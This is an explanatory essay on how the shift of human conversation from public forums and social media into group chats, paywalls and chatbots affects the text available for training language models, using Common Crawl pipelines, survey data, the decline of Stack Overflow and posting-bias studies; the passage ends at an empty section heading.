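# The move of human conversation into closed channels and its effect on language-model training data

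## How public conversation becomes training data

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text. Developers train it on trillions of words, and much of what it learns about how people argue, console one another or give advice comes from forum threads, blogs and comment sections on the public web. Some of that conversation now happens in group chats, communities that require a login, paid newsletters and private sessions with chatbots. Many websites have also begun to refuse access to the programs that collect text for training. If the people and subjects that remain on the public web differ from those that have left, models learn from a skewed sample. Researchers have measured separate steps in this process, but no study follows it from a person who stops posting to a change in a finished model's answers.

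### From a forum thread to a corpus

In an invented example, a mother asks on a regional parenting forum whether to let her sixteen-year-old leave school for an apprenticeship. Forty people answer over a week. Some left school for apprenticeships themselves, two start an argument, and several write only "this".

Before the parenting thread can become training data, a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, has to collect it. Most open corpora (collections of training text) begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new archive of crawled pages roughly every month. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, called Common Crawl arguably a foundational building block of language models. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, and others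 buy crawled data. The AI company Reflection built its newest model from third-party crawls plus a selected part of Common Crawl, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). None of these crawls is complete, so the thread can be lost at this first step because no crawler visited its page.

If a crawler does visit, it downloads the page's HTML code, and another program extracts the readable text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they did this for FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from 96 Common Crawl archives. They rejected Common Crawl's own text version because it kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. They then blocked adult sites by address and kept only documents that a language classifier scored as English, a step that would remove a conversation in Polish. About 40 percent of documents pass the language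 test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), a sister project that starts from the other 60 percent.

The next rules test the shape of the text, and they are more likely to remove a conversation than an article. FineWeb's pipeline deletes a whole document if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if 10 percent or more of its characters are in repeated lines, or if 67 percent or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Suppose the extractor leaves each reply as four lines: a username, a date, the word "Quote" and one paragraph of advice. Three-quarters of the lines are then short, so the pipeline deletes the thread, however good the advice. Removing the short lines first might save it, but the pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filters whole documents before it removes buttons and counters. Quotation can also get a thread deleted. If ten replies each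 repeat the same 100-character sentence in a thread of 7,500 characters, repeated lines make up 13 percent of the text, which is over the 10 percent limit.

Penedo and colleagues kept these three rules because together they raised average benchmark scores by about 1 percent while removing about 22 percent of the tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one). Such rules remove more of some kinds of writing than others. The Reflection Team found that a standard set would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it wanted to keep, so it now separates technical pages early and filters them differently. Casual conversation also has odd line lengths and poor punctuation, so it is reasonable to guess that it suffers comparable losses, but the Reflection Team's figures cover only technical text.

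Developers then remove duplicates. A crawler may capture the same thread in March with twelve replies and again in May with forty. The developers of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, keep the most recent version from each cluster of near-copies, as *Olmo 3* (2025) explains. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates only within each archive, so a thread that stays online for years can enter their corpus many times. They had tried removing duplicates across archives, but this stripped the oldest archives of as much as 90 percent of their text, and in the archive they examined, the text that remained was worse than the text they had removed.

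A thread that gets through all this must still score well with a quality classifier, a small model that rates each document. Classifiers differ a lot in which documents they score highly. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus by format and compared what two popular classifiers select from it. FineWeb-Edu scores educational value, while DCLM-fasttext scores resemblance to a reference set that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both increase the share of question-and-answer forums, but DCLM-fasttext keeps far more comment sections, a category that includes discussion forums because the labelling model could not tell the two apart. So the mother's thread may do well if it reads as a question with answers and badly if it reads as chat. Penedo and colleagues saw a related effect in their trained models. The one trained on FineWeb usually predicted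 text from Reddit and 4chan better than the one trained on the educational subset.

In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo team divided its web text into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, trained many tiny models on different proportions, and chose the mixture predicted to give the best benchmark results. That mixture greatly increases the share of science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the team repeats the best documents and leaves out the worst. In the team's illustration, the top 5 percent appears seven times and the bottom 40 percent is removed, so a parenting thread in the thirtieth percentile would be dropped even though it had passed every earlier test.

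| Stage of the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
| After address, length, repetition and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

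The last figure is just over 1 percent of the first, but the first includes many repeat captures of the same pages. The fairer comparison is with the de-duplicated documents, about a third of which reach the final mixture.

The effect of losing a forum also depends on a model's training mix. Common Crawl pages supply 76 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. In Beam, Reflection's model, general English web text supplies 35 percent, code slightly more, and science and technical text 24 percent. The categories do not match exactly, since some of Beam's technical text also comes from web pages, but ordinary conversation has become a smaller part of some current training mixes.

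### From a corpus to a model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and the largest by volume of text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of T tokens, training adjusts the model so as to reduce the loss

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all positions t, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose one reply in the thread runs "I left at sixteen and never regretted it". If the model gives "regretted" a probability of 0.2, that position adds −log 0.2, or about 1.6, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds about 0.7.

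It matters who is in the corpus because this formula doesn't account for who wrote a token or how many people share the opinion in it. Subject to the filters, someone who posts a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of someone who posts once, and someone who only talks in a family chat has none.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it example answers, train it on pairs in which one answer is better than the other, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and a reward strengthens the successful ones. Post-training has grown. Olmo 3's pretraining took about 47 days and its post-training about nine. The Reflection Team pretrained Beam for slightly less than four weeks on 6,144 processors, then ran reinforcement learning for four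 weeks on about 10,500. Whether the influence of the original text survives this much post-training is a disputed empirical question.

### Forum votes as a stand-in for human judgment

Public forums have provided their members' votes as well as text. Researchers have used those votes at least twice to teach a model what people think is good.

The earlier case is WebText, the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2. Radford and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted pages that people had found worth reading, but hiring people to check them was too expensive. Instead, they used pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of votes for and against. The corpus contained the linked pages, not the Reddit discussions, though later accounts sometimes confuse the two. According to Penedo and colleagues, OpenAI then filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3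 with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, so Reddit votes indirectly helped select pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used votes more directly, to train a preference model. This model gives each answer a score r and learns to score the better answer of a pair higher by reducing log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better)). Because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, the team began with existing pairs, drawn from Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments with different vote scores and from Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed. After this "preference model pretraining", the model needed fewer new human comparisons to learn a new task.

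Votes on public forums were once a main source of evidence about what people value, but developers now have several others. The Olmo team still trains its quality classifier partly on ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The classifier's other examples of good text are mostly chatbot dialogues, some of them wholly synthetic.

### Public to people, closed to crawlers

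Some pages that any person can read are out of a crawler's reach. Common Crawl's executive director says in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that its crawler does not log in, does not go behind paywalls and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website states which crawlers may fetch which pages. The piece was a reply to an article in The Atlantic that had accused the organisation of lying to publishers. Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, and other crawlers may behave differently. For training data, the "open web" therefore means pages that a crawler can fetch without logging in, paying or overriding a refusal, which is a good deal less than what people can read.

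When commentators say that the internet is closing, they may mean any of three events, and the parenting forum shows how different these are.

If parents on a public forum move to a WhatsApp group, next year's question about apprenticeships never becomes a web page. The old thread stays online and copies remain in past crawls, so the training data loses new conversation, such as new slang, new worries and opinions about recent events.

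A forum's owner might require a login or a subscription. People go on writing just as much, and the owner can still train on the text in its database or license it, so only outsiders lose access.

The site's owner might instead leave every page open to readers and add a robots.txt file that asks crawlers not to collect them. Visitors would notice no difference. A company can still take the text by ignoring the file, or may get permission by paying.

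Evidence for one of these is therefore poor evidence for another. A rise in robots.txt refusals does not show that people are posting less, and a survey in which people report posting less does not show that websites have restricted access to their archives. The events can also happen together, as when a social network requires a login and refuses crawlers.

Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of Kickstarter, described people's retreat from the public internet in a 2019 essay, *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*. He took from Liu Cixin's science fiction the image of a forest that seems lifeless at night because its animals keep silent for fear of predators. Online, the predators are advertisers, trolls and mobs, and people respond by retreating to newsletters, private chat channels and invitation-only groups. The writer Venkatesh Rao called such places the "cozy web". Both writers suggest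 why people moved, but neither measured how many did. If hostility drives people out, those who attract the most of it, or tolerate it least, presumably go first. The public text left behind would then suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when the chance of being in a sample depends on the thing one wants to measure.

How much the open-web sample loses when people move to closed channels depends on where they were talking before. It probably loses little when they leave Facebook or X, because Common Crawl has relatively few pages from either. In its table of the 500 domains with the most pages in the December 2025 crawl, Blogspot.com, which hosts Google's Blogger blogs, comes first with 19.4 million pages, about 0.9 percent of the crawl. Substack.com has 266,305 and livejournal.com 148,677. Facebook.com, x.com and twitter.com are not in the table. The last domain listed has 77,909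 pages, so each of those three has fewer than that, or less than one page for every 248 from Blogspot.

The table is an imperfect measure of conversation because it counts pages, and a page may hold one sentence or a hundred replies. Blogspot's total combines some 244,000 separate addresses. A single crawl also understates what the archive holds, because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026), and finished threads seldom change. One month of data also can't show that coverage was always thin. The summary of Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* lists Facebook among a "growing number" of sites that block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages, so coverage may have been better in earlier years. Reddit is also missing from the table, although Wettig and colleagues name it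 among the sources developers used to build early corpora.

Even with those reservations, the gap is very large. When a family moves its chatter from Facebook to WhatsApp, today's open crawl loses almost nothing, because it contained very little of that chatter. If a parenting forum shuts down, or a blogger starts writing only for paying subscribers, the crawl loses text it would otherwise have gathered. This is an inference from page counts, and it applies only to developers who depend on open crawls, not to the companies that own the social networks.

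## How much conversation has left public view

A person who stops posting on a public site may have gone quiet, moved to a group chat or started asking a chatbot the same questions. In all three cases, the site has only an account with no new posts. A person who goes quiet leaves no text, a group chat leaves text that outsiders cannot read, and a chatbot's owner may be able to train on what people type. Most available measurements are surveys about posting, which don't distinguish between the three cases. Researchers have come closest to distinguishing them for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

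### Fewer people say they post

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 adults in the autumn of 2025. According to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 49 percent of adult social media users now post, share or comment, down from 61 percent in 2024. The share of adults who worry that their posts could cause them problems later rose from 43 percent to 49 percent in a year.

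Taken at face value, the first figure means about one active user in five stopped within a year or so, but Ofcom changed its method and calls this year's trends only indicative. In the same release, the share of people exploring new websites fell by 14 points, and the share who think the benefits of being online outweigh the risks fell by 13. Similar falls in three different measures may reflect a change in public mood, or Ofcom may have reached a different mix of people with its new method.

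Ofcom also interviews about 20 people at length every year, and these interviews give some idea of why people post less. Some participants have stopped posting. Others still post but now prefer Instagram Stories to permanent posts. Stories disappear after a day, usually before a crawler could reach them.

There is also a little evidence on chatbots. Ofcom found that 54 percent of UK adults use AI tools and that 12 percent of those users, or 6 or 7 percent of all adults, use them for conversation. Some interviewees had asked an AI for advice about a break-up. They might once have asked on a public forum, or privately asked a sister or close friend, and the published figures do not show which.

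The American evidence points the same way, but more weakly. In May 2025 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,737 US social media users whether they posted more or less on their preferred platform than a year before. Of these, 28 percent said less, 21 percent said more and 46 percent said the same (*Passive Scrolling, Instead of Posting, Is the Norm On Social Media Now*, 2025).

A seven-point gap between "less" and "more" is almost no help in estimating the volume of text, which is what matters for a corpus. If 100 users each posted ten times a month, and 28 of them cut back to five posts while 21 went up to seventeen, the total would still rise from 1,000 to 1,007. The decline may be much steeper on some platforms. The social scientist Petter Törnberg found that posting on Facebook and X fell by nearly half.

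Even a steep decline in social media posting would take little text from the open crawl, which already had few pages from Facebook or X. Neither Ofcom nor Morning Consult gives separate figures for forums and blogs, which supply far more of the crawled text. Their surveys are therefore decent evidence that people have become warier of posting on social media, but little evidence that training corpora have lost much as a result.

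### Reddit and TikTok have grown

Several public platforms are not shrinking, which suggests that people are not simply retreating from them. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults. The share who ever use Reddit rose from 18 percent in 2021 to 26 percent in 2025. Over the same period, TikTok rose from 21 to 37 percent and Instagram from 40 to 50 percent, while YouTube and Facebook, the most widely used platforms, stayed roughly level.

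Pew interviewed people by phone until 2021 and has since used the web and mail, adding phone back in 2024, so its researchers are cautious about comparing results across that change. Pew also measures only whether people ever use a platform, so someone who reads Reddit but never posts counts the same as a moderator. Pew's and Ofcom's figures can therefore both be right if more people use the platforms but a smaller share of them write there.

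X is the clearest case of a large public platform losing users. Its overall use fell 7 points to 17 percent, according to Press Gazette's report on the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026. X's own legal disclosures show that its EU user numbers fell by about 15 percent in the second half of 2025 and then stayed near the lower level (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to lose EU users*). Those who left have not obviously gone to its imitators. In Pew's survey, 21 percent of US adults used X, 8 percent used Threads and 4 percent used Bluesky.

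The growth of Reddit and TikTok adds less to open training data than one might expect. Talk on TikTok is mostly speech in videos, which a text crawler will miss. Reddit is text, and much of it is the same kind of advice and argument that the parenting forum held, but Reddit is missing from Common Crawl's list of its largest domains. A parent who leaves the old forum for a Reddit community is still posting in public, but the open crawl probably no longer collects those posts.

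### Messaging apps and group chats

There is less direct evidence that conversation has moved into messaging than the idea's popularity suggests. WhatsApp is growing, and Pew found that 32 percent of US adults used it in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2021. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) also lists it among the platforms whose use for news has risen steadily in recent years. For that report, the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In India, 56 percent of respondents get news on WhatsApp, according to The News Minute. Messaging in general has not grown in the same way, since Facebook Messenger has grown little as a news source over the past decade.

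None of these figures shows that conversation moved from public to private channels. Someone who gets news on WhatsApp may only be reading articles that relatives forward. Someone who installs it may be replacing text messages and phone calls, which were never public. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* notes that in the US WhatsApp is most popular among Asian and Hispanic users. That would fit people adopting the app to keep in touch with family abroad, though Pew did not ask about motives. User totals for Telegram or Discord would have the same weakness. To show a transfer, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years and count both their public posts and their private messages, which encryption makes very hard to count.

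The best-documented move into closed channels involves a small number of very prominent people. For *The group chats that changed America* (2025), Ben Smith, who edits the news site Semafor, spoke to roughly 20 members of private chats among technology investors, founders, writers and political activists. According to friends of both men, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Sriram Krishnan, who later joined Andreessen's firm, discussed in the spring of 2020 how to recreate the early Hacker News, a public message board for programmers and start-up founders. They settled on group chats. Krishnan's first WhatsApp group had a dozen members, and within a year he had started dozens more groups. A later Signal group, Chatham House, reached 300 members.

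Andreessen has attributed the move to hostility on social media. He said on a podcast that without censorship, "all of these conversations would have happened in public". This is about the closest anyone has come to describing conversation moving directly from public to private channels, and in the Hacker News case the abandoned alternative was an ordinary public website. But this is one participant's account of why the group did something it is proud of. Influential people also had private group conversations long before WhatsApp. Smith, for example, belonged to JournoList, an email group with hundreds of members that closed after a leak in 2010.

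These people also kept writing in public. Smith says the chats' influence spread through X, Substack newsletters and podcasts. Thomas Chatterton Williams, a writer who belonged to one of the groups, said that an outsider would think everyone was "arriving at conclusions independently" when a small group had been talking among themselves. If Williams is right, the public record contains their conclusions but not the arguments that produced them. Training data drawn from that record would include the same view from many apparently separate authors. Nobody has tested this effect, which differs from the damage caused by missing text and would not show up in a count of posts.

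Some private conversation has been permanently lost. Members of group chats often set messages to delete themselves, and those from one of the main early groups no longer exist in the chat. No later licence or policy change could turn deleted messages into training data.

The movement can also reverse. By early 2025 Andreessen thought that much of this talk could return to public view, because X had moved to the right under Elon Musk. Another participant told Smith that people were now afraid to criticize Trump there. A change in a platform's politics may therefore bring one group back and drive another away, which would change the mix of opinions considerably even if the total amount of public conversation stayed about the same.

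Accounts like Smith's have helped make the wider claim sound settled. In its introduction to *The rise of the "Splinternet"*, the American radio programme Marketplace (2025) said that many of society's most consequential conversations "went private" and cited the Semafor article as support. The habits of a few hundred investors and writers are weak evidence about those of other people.

### The collapse of Stack Overflow

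Stack Overflow is a far better case study, because anyone can read its threads without an account and count its questions, and because its text certainly reached language models. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, was a core part of The Pile, an open training corpus, and of the training data for Meta's LLaMA.

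The table gives the number of new questions posted each month. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, collected these counts from the network's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
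| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Questions from older months have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably a little steeper than the table shows. Recent counts also vary. For July 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported 1,442 questions and the Chinese outlet Huxiu 1,304, while the query that KIberblick cites in late October gave 1,175. These differences are tiny compared with the fall of more than 99 percent from the peak.

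### What ChatGPT's release did

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) tried to separate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow from other causes of the site's decline. They compared it with four similar forums where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were mathematics sites, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT at the time was bad at advanced mathematics. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

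They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose posting on Stack Overflow falls by 30 percent over some period and posting on the comparison forums falls by 10 percent. Stack Overflow then has 0.70 of its old activity and the others 0.90, and 0.70 divided by 0.90 is 0.78, so the estimated effect is a fall of 22 percent. The actual model was

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β · Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ,

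where Postsₚₜ is the number of questions and answers on platform p in week t. The term αₚ absorbs lasting differences in size between platforms, λₜ absorbs anything that hit all of them in the same week, such as a holiday, and ε is whatever remains. Treated equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the others.

With 48 weeks of data before ChatGPT's release and 25 after it, β was −0.163, an average fall of 15 percent. The effect grew as people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. In raw numbers, weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, compared with a decline of about 7,000 a year over the previous six years.

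The result depends on the assumption that activity on all five forums would have kept moving together without ChatGPT. It had done so beforehand, and the estimate held when the researchers left out the Russian and Chinese sites. Any use of ChatGPT on the comparison forums would make the estimate too small, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25 percent a lower bound. That figure covers questions and answers together, which people often leave out when they repeat it. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 percent, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

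Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*. They compared Stack Overflow's traffic with a weighted mix of other popular websites whose visits had tracked it closely before the release. By that measure, the site lost about a million visits a day, or 12 percent. The number of questions on its 50 most popular topics also fell markedly compared with the same months a year earlier.

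Burtch and colleagues then ran the same comparison on Reddit communities that discuss the same programming topics, and found no decline. They attribute the difference to social ties. Stack Overflow exists for exchanging information, whereas people also use Reddit to socialize. That seems plausible, though they didn't measure anyone's ties, and the difference may arise simply because Reddit's programmers also post news, jokes and complaints about work, which a chatbot doesn't replace. Their data stop in March 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old.

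The Reddit result matters for conversation outside programming. The mother in the previous section who asked about apprenticeships could have got the rules on leaving school from a chatbot, but not replies from forty parents who had been through it. If Burtch and colleagues' explanation is right, forums of that kind should lose less activity to chatbots than Stack Overflow did, but none of the researchers cited here has measured a parenting forum.

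### Other reasons for the decline

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow had been falling for more than eight years before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain the whole decline. Many programmers blame the way the site treated people. Volunteer moderators closed questions quickly, often as duplicates, and beginners complained of a harsh tone. According to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), the site moderated strictly from 2014 on, and nearly half of new users' questions were closed or downvoted. People may also ask less because the site already has over 24 million questions, and a programmer who finds an old answer has no reason to ask again.

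Both explanations fit the long decline before 2022, but they explain the later decline much less well. The monthly count of questions fell by about 7 percent a year between the peak and November 2022, then by about 71 percent a year until September 2026. At the earlier pace, the site would have received about 80,000 questions in September 2026, but it received 969. Moderation did not tighten enough in December 2022 to explain the change. Three of the four comparison forums belong to the same network and also have long archives, yet they did not drop in the same way when ChatGPT appeared.

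The causal estimates cover only the beginning of this collapse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues deliberately stopped at May 2023 because better models had by then become available in Russia and China and could do mathematics, so no unaffected forum remained for comparison. No comparable estimate exists for the fall from roughly 100,000 questions a month to under 1,000, but it coincided with growing use of AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using them rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025.

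Some of the later fall may also have been self-reinforcing. After ChatGPT's release, experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people are looking. When fewer questions get answered, people have less reason to ask, which leaves fewer questions to answer. If so, AI started the collapse, and a friendlier site might have withstood it longer.

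There is fairly good evidence that, in the early period, the missing questions went to chatbots. Posting fell more for programming languages with more public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and ChatGPT had trained on data from GitHub. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, developers who used ChatGPT were slightly less likely to contribute than otherwise similar developers who did not, with a difference of 0.8 percentage points for weekly contribution. The true difference is probably larger, because people who had already left the site were less likely to answer its survey.

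Programmers who don't post a question on a public forum may ask a chatbot, but they may also ask colleagues in a company chat or on a Discord server, and neither of the 2024 studies counted those. The question count is therefore a less clean measure than PPC Land suggests when it describes the count as recording a single choice between a public web form and a chatbot. Huxiu raises another possibility, that programmers no longer ask at all because assistants are built into their programming software. If an agent reads the error message and repairs the code by itself, no person ever puts the problem into words. A chatbot company may have a log of the repair, but the log won't contain the kind of question a person would have posted on a forum.

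### Which questions and people remain

Stack Overflow's management has argued that the site is changing, not dying. According to a company statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64 percent of respondents to the company's latest survey visit less often for simple questions, while developers also report asking more advanced ones. The survey's respondents are an increasingly selected group, since it drew 30,903 responses in 2026, down from 89,184 in 2023.

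Independent research supports the claim about difficulty. Han and colleagues took 30 questions a day from 2020 to 2025 and had an AI model grade them as basic, intermediate or advanced. Among Python questions, the basic share fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while the advanced share rose from 15 to 54 percent. Basic questions declined fastest on topics where the site already had plenty of material, which is where a model trained on that material should do well.

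These are shares of a total that was itself collapsing. If Python's proportions held across the whole site, it received around 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of about 86 percent. Easy questions fell even further, but the loss of advanced ones is probably more serious for model developers, because the old archive still covers basics such as how to reverse a list but has nothing on a library released last spring.

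Researchers disagree about which people left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newcomers were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8 percent relative to the comparison forums, while posts by people with one to 100 earlier posts fell by about a fifth and those by the most experienced users fell by about 15 percent. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

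Part of the disagreement may come from what each team counted. Burtch and colleagues looked at the people asking questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also counted answers, many of which experienced users write. Beginners could be asking less while experts answer less, which would deprive the corpus of both questions and reliable answers.

A similar separation may be under way on GitHub, where developers also review and discuss one another's code. *Coding Alone?* (2026) followed individual developers and found that the link between their output and their participation in public reviews, comments and mentions had weakened. The decline was milder for contact with new people and across projects. The paper treats reliance on AI as a plausible explanation, but it measured only public activity, so it can't distinguish developers who now discuss code in a private company chat from those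 who ask an AI assistant.

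## Who still posts in public, and what they leave unsaid

The move to closed channels can shrink a training corpus and also change its mix of opinions in two ways. People with certain views may stop posting at higher rates, which makes those views rarer in public text. People who stay may also write one thing in public and say another in private, so even a complete record of public posts would misrepresent what they think. Researchers have much better measurements of who posts than of what people hold back.

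### Who stopped posting on Facebook and X

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) compares two rounds of the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that interviews US citizens before and after presidential elections. The survey picks home addresses at random, so it reaches people whom panels of online volunteers miss. It had 7,449 respondents after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election.

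The survey asked how often people visited Facebook and Twitter (now X) and how often they posted about politics there. Törnberg converted the answers about posting into scores, from 20 for people who posted several times a day, through 10, 5 and 2, down to 0 for people who never did. The volume of posts on a platform is then

V = Σ wᵢ · fᵢ,

where fᵢ is person i's score and wᵢ is that person's survey weight, which corrects for groups that are too common or too rare among the respondents. Between 2020 and 2024 this volume fell by nearly half on both platforms. Because the question was about politics, the result may not hold for family news or requests for advice, although Ofcom's survey found fewer British adults posting anything at all. The starting point was also unusual. In 2020 a pandemic kept people at home during a bitter election, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

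The same scores show whose posts disappeared. If a platform had six Democratic voters who each scored 2 and four Republican voters who each scored 5, Democrats would lead by 20 points among users, but Republicans would write 20 of every 32 posts and so lead by 25 points among posts.

In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts on X was about 56 points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024 Republican voters were modestly ahead, a swing of about 73 points, even though X's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. A rough calculation, which ignores non-voters and small parties, suggests that the balance shifted mainly because Democrats posted less. Of every 100 posts in 2020, Democrats wrote 78 and Republicans 22. If the total then halved to 50, Democrats wrote about 21 in 2024 and Republicans about 29. Törnberg notes that Democrats still visit X but post far less. On Facebook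 the balance moved only modestly towards Republicans.

The direction of the swing on X is more certain than its size. Only a small part of the sample posts about politics there, and the scoring gives the most frequent posters ten times the weight of the least frequent, so different scores would change the estimate. Törnberg also classified people by their vote in each year's election, so someone who posted daily in both years and switched from Biden to Trump would add to the swing even if nobody had left the platform.

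### Hostile partisans and heavy posters

Respondents also rated each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer". Törnberg used the gap between a person's two ratings to measure affective polarization, meaning warmth towards one's own party combined with dislike of the other. Someone who gives one party 90 and the other 10 scores 80. On both platforms, people with wider gaps posted about politics more often. Posting fell at every level of polarization between 2020 and 2024, but people with wider gaps still posted more. Törnberg reports in the results section that this link grew stronger, especially on X, but claims in the conclusion only that it persisted.

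Törnberg found that posting became slightly more evenly spread among users. The new political balance on X therefore seems to come from a change in which people post, rather than from a few people writing a larger share of the posts. The survey can't rule out that a few extremely frequent posters now write a larger share, though, because its highest category groups people who post three times a day with those who post two hundred times.

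These findings all depend on people describing their own habits correctly, which they often don't. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* compared users' answers with their actual accounts. Among those who said their account was private, or who weren't sure, 83 percent had a public one. Such errors would matter little to Törnberg's comparison if they were equally common in both years. But Democrats who had come to disapprove of X by 2024 might have been reluctant to admit to posting there, which would exaggerate the swing.

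Open crawls hold so little of X that the swing matters here mainly as a warning. In four years, the politics of the platform's text swung much further than the politics of its users, so a researcher who counted only users would have missed most of the change. The same could happen on forums and blogs, but the election survey has no posting data for them.

Reddit's users remained mostly Democratic, disproportionately male and highly educated, although the share of women grew and the share of people under 30 fell. The share of people who use no social media rose by about 12 points among those aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30, but changed little among other ages. Nobody has shown that these two groups also write less on the open web, but if they do, a training corpus would gradually contain less of their writing.

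### A few people write most of the posts

Public text overrepresented a minority long before anyone worried about group chats, and pretraining does not correct for this. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center collected every tweet from 917 US adults with public accounts. The most active quarter wrote 97 percent of them. On average, a person in that quarter wrote 97 times as much as a person in the rest, whose median was no tweets in a month. Pew Research Center (2024) found the same imbalance on TikTok, where the quarter of US adult users who posted most made 98 percent of the group's public videos.

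Unequal volume distorts opinion only if heavy posters think differently from everyone else. Pew's researchers found that heavy and light tweeters in 2021 were fairly similar in their basic demographics and attitudes, but the heavy ones were younger, with 44 percent under 30 compared with 20 percent of the light ones. Retweets made up 49 percent of what the most active quarter of users posted and original tweets only 14 percent, so a developer who removed duplicates from a collection of their tweets would discard a good deal of it.

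Politics is different, because most people on these platforms read about it without writing about it. McClain, Anderson and Gelles-Watnick (2024) surveyed 10,287 American internet users for *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*. The last column of the table covers people who post on the platform but never about politics.

| Platform | See at least some politics | Post at least some politics | Avoid it because politics doesn't belong there |
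|---|---|---|---|
| X | 74% | 14% | 36% |
| Facebook | 52% | 11% | 67% |
| TikTok | 45% | 7% | 47% |
| Instagram | 36% | 8% | 60% |

Fear is a common reason too. Among people who keep politics out of their posts, 48 percent on Facebook, 44 percent on Instagram and 35 percent on TikTok said they didn't want people to criticize or harass them. But on Facebook and Instagram, more people said politics was out of place there. Someone who posts about gardening and thinks Facebook is the wrong place to argue about tax isn't hiding her view on tax, but it is still missing from her posts.

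A person can be present in a corpus on one subject and absent on another. Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* (2023) describes a model for estimating this. The researchers use representative surveys to work out who could have joined a discussion, then compare them with those who did. One of the researchers, Soroush Vosoughi, points out that even if everyone were on Twitter, they might speak only on topics that interested them or that they felt comfortable discussing in public. A corpus drawn from a representative set of people could therefore still be unrepresentative on immigration or abortion.

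### Why some people never post

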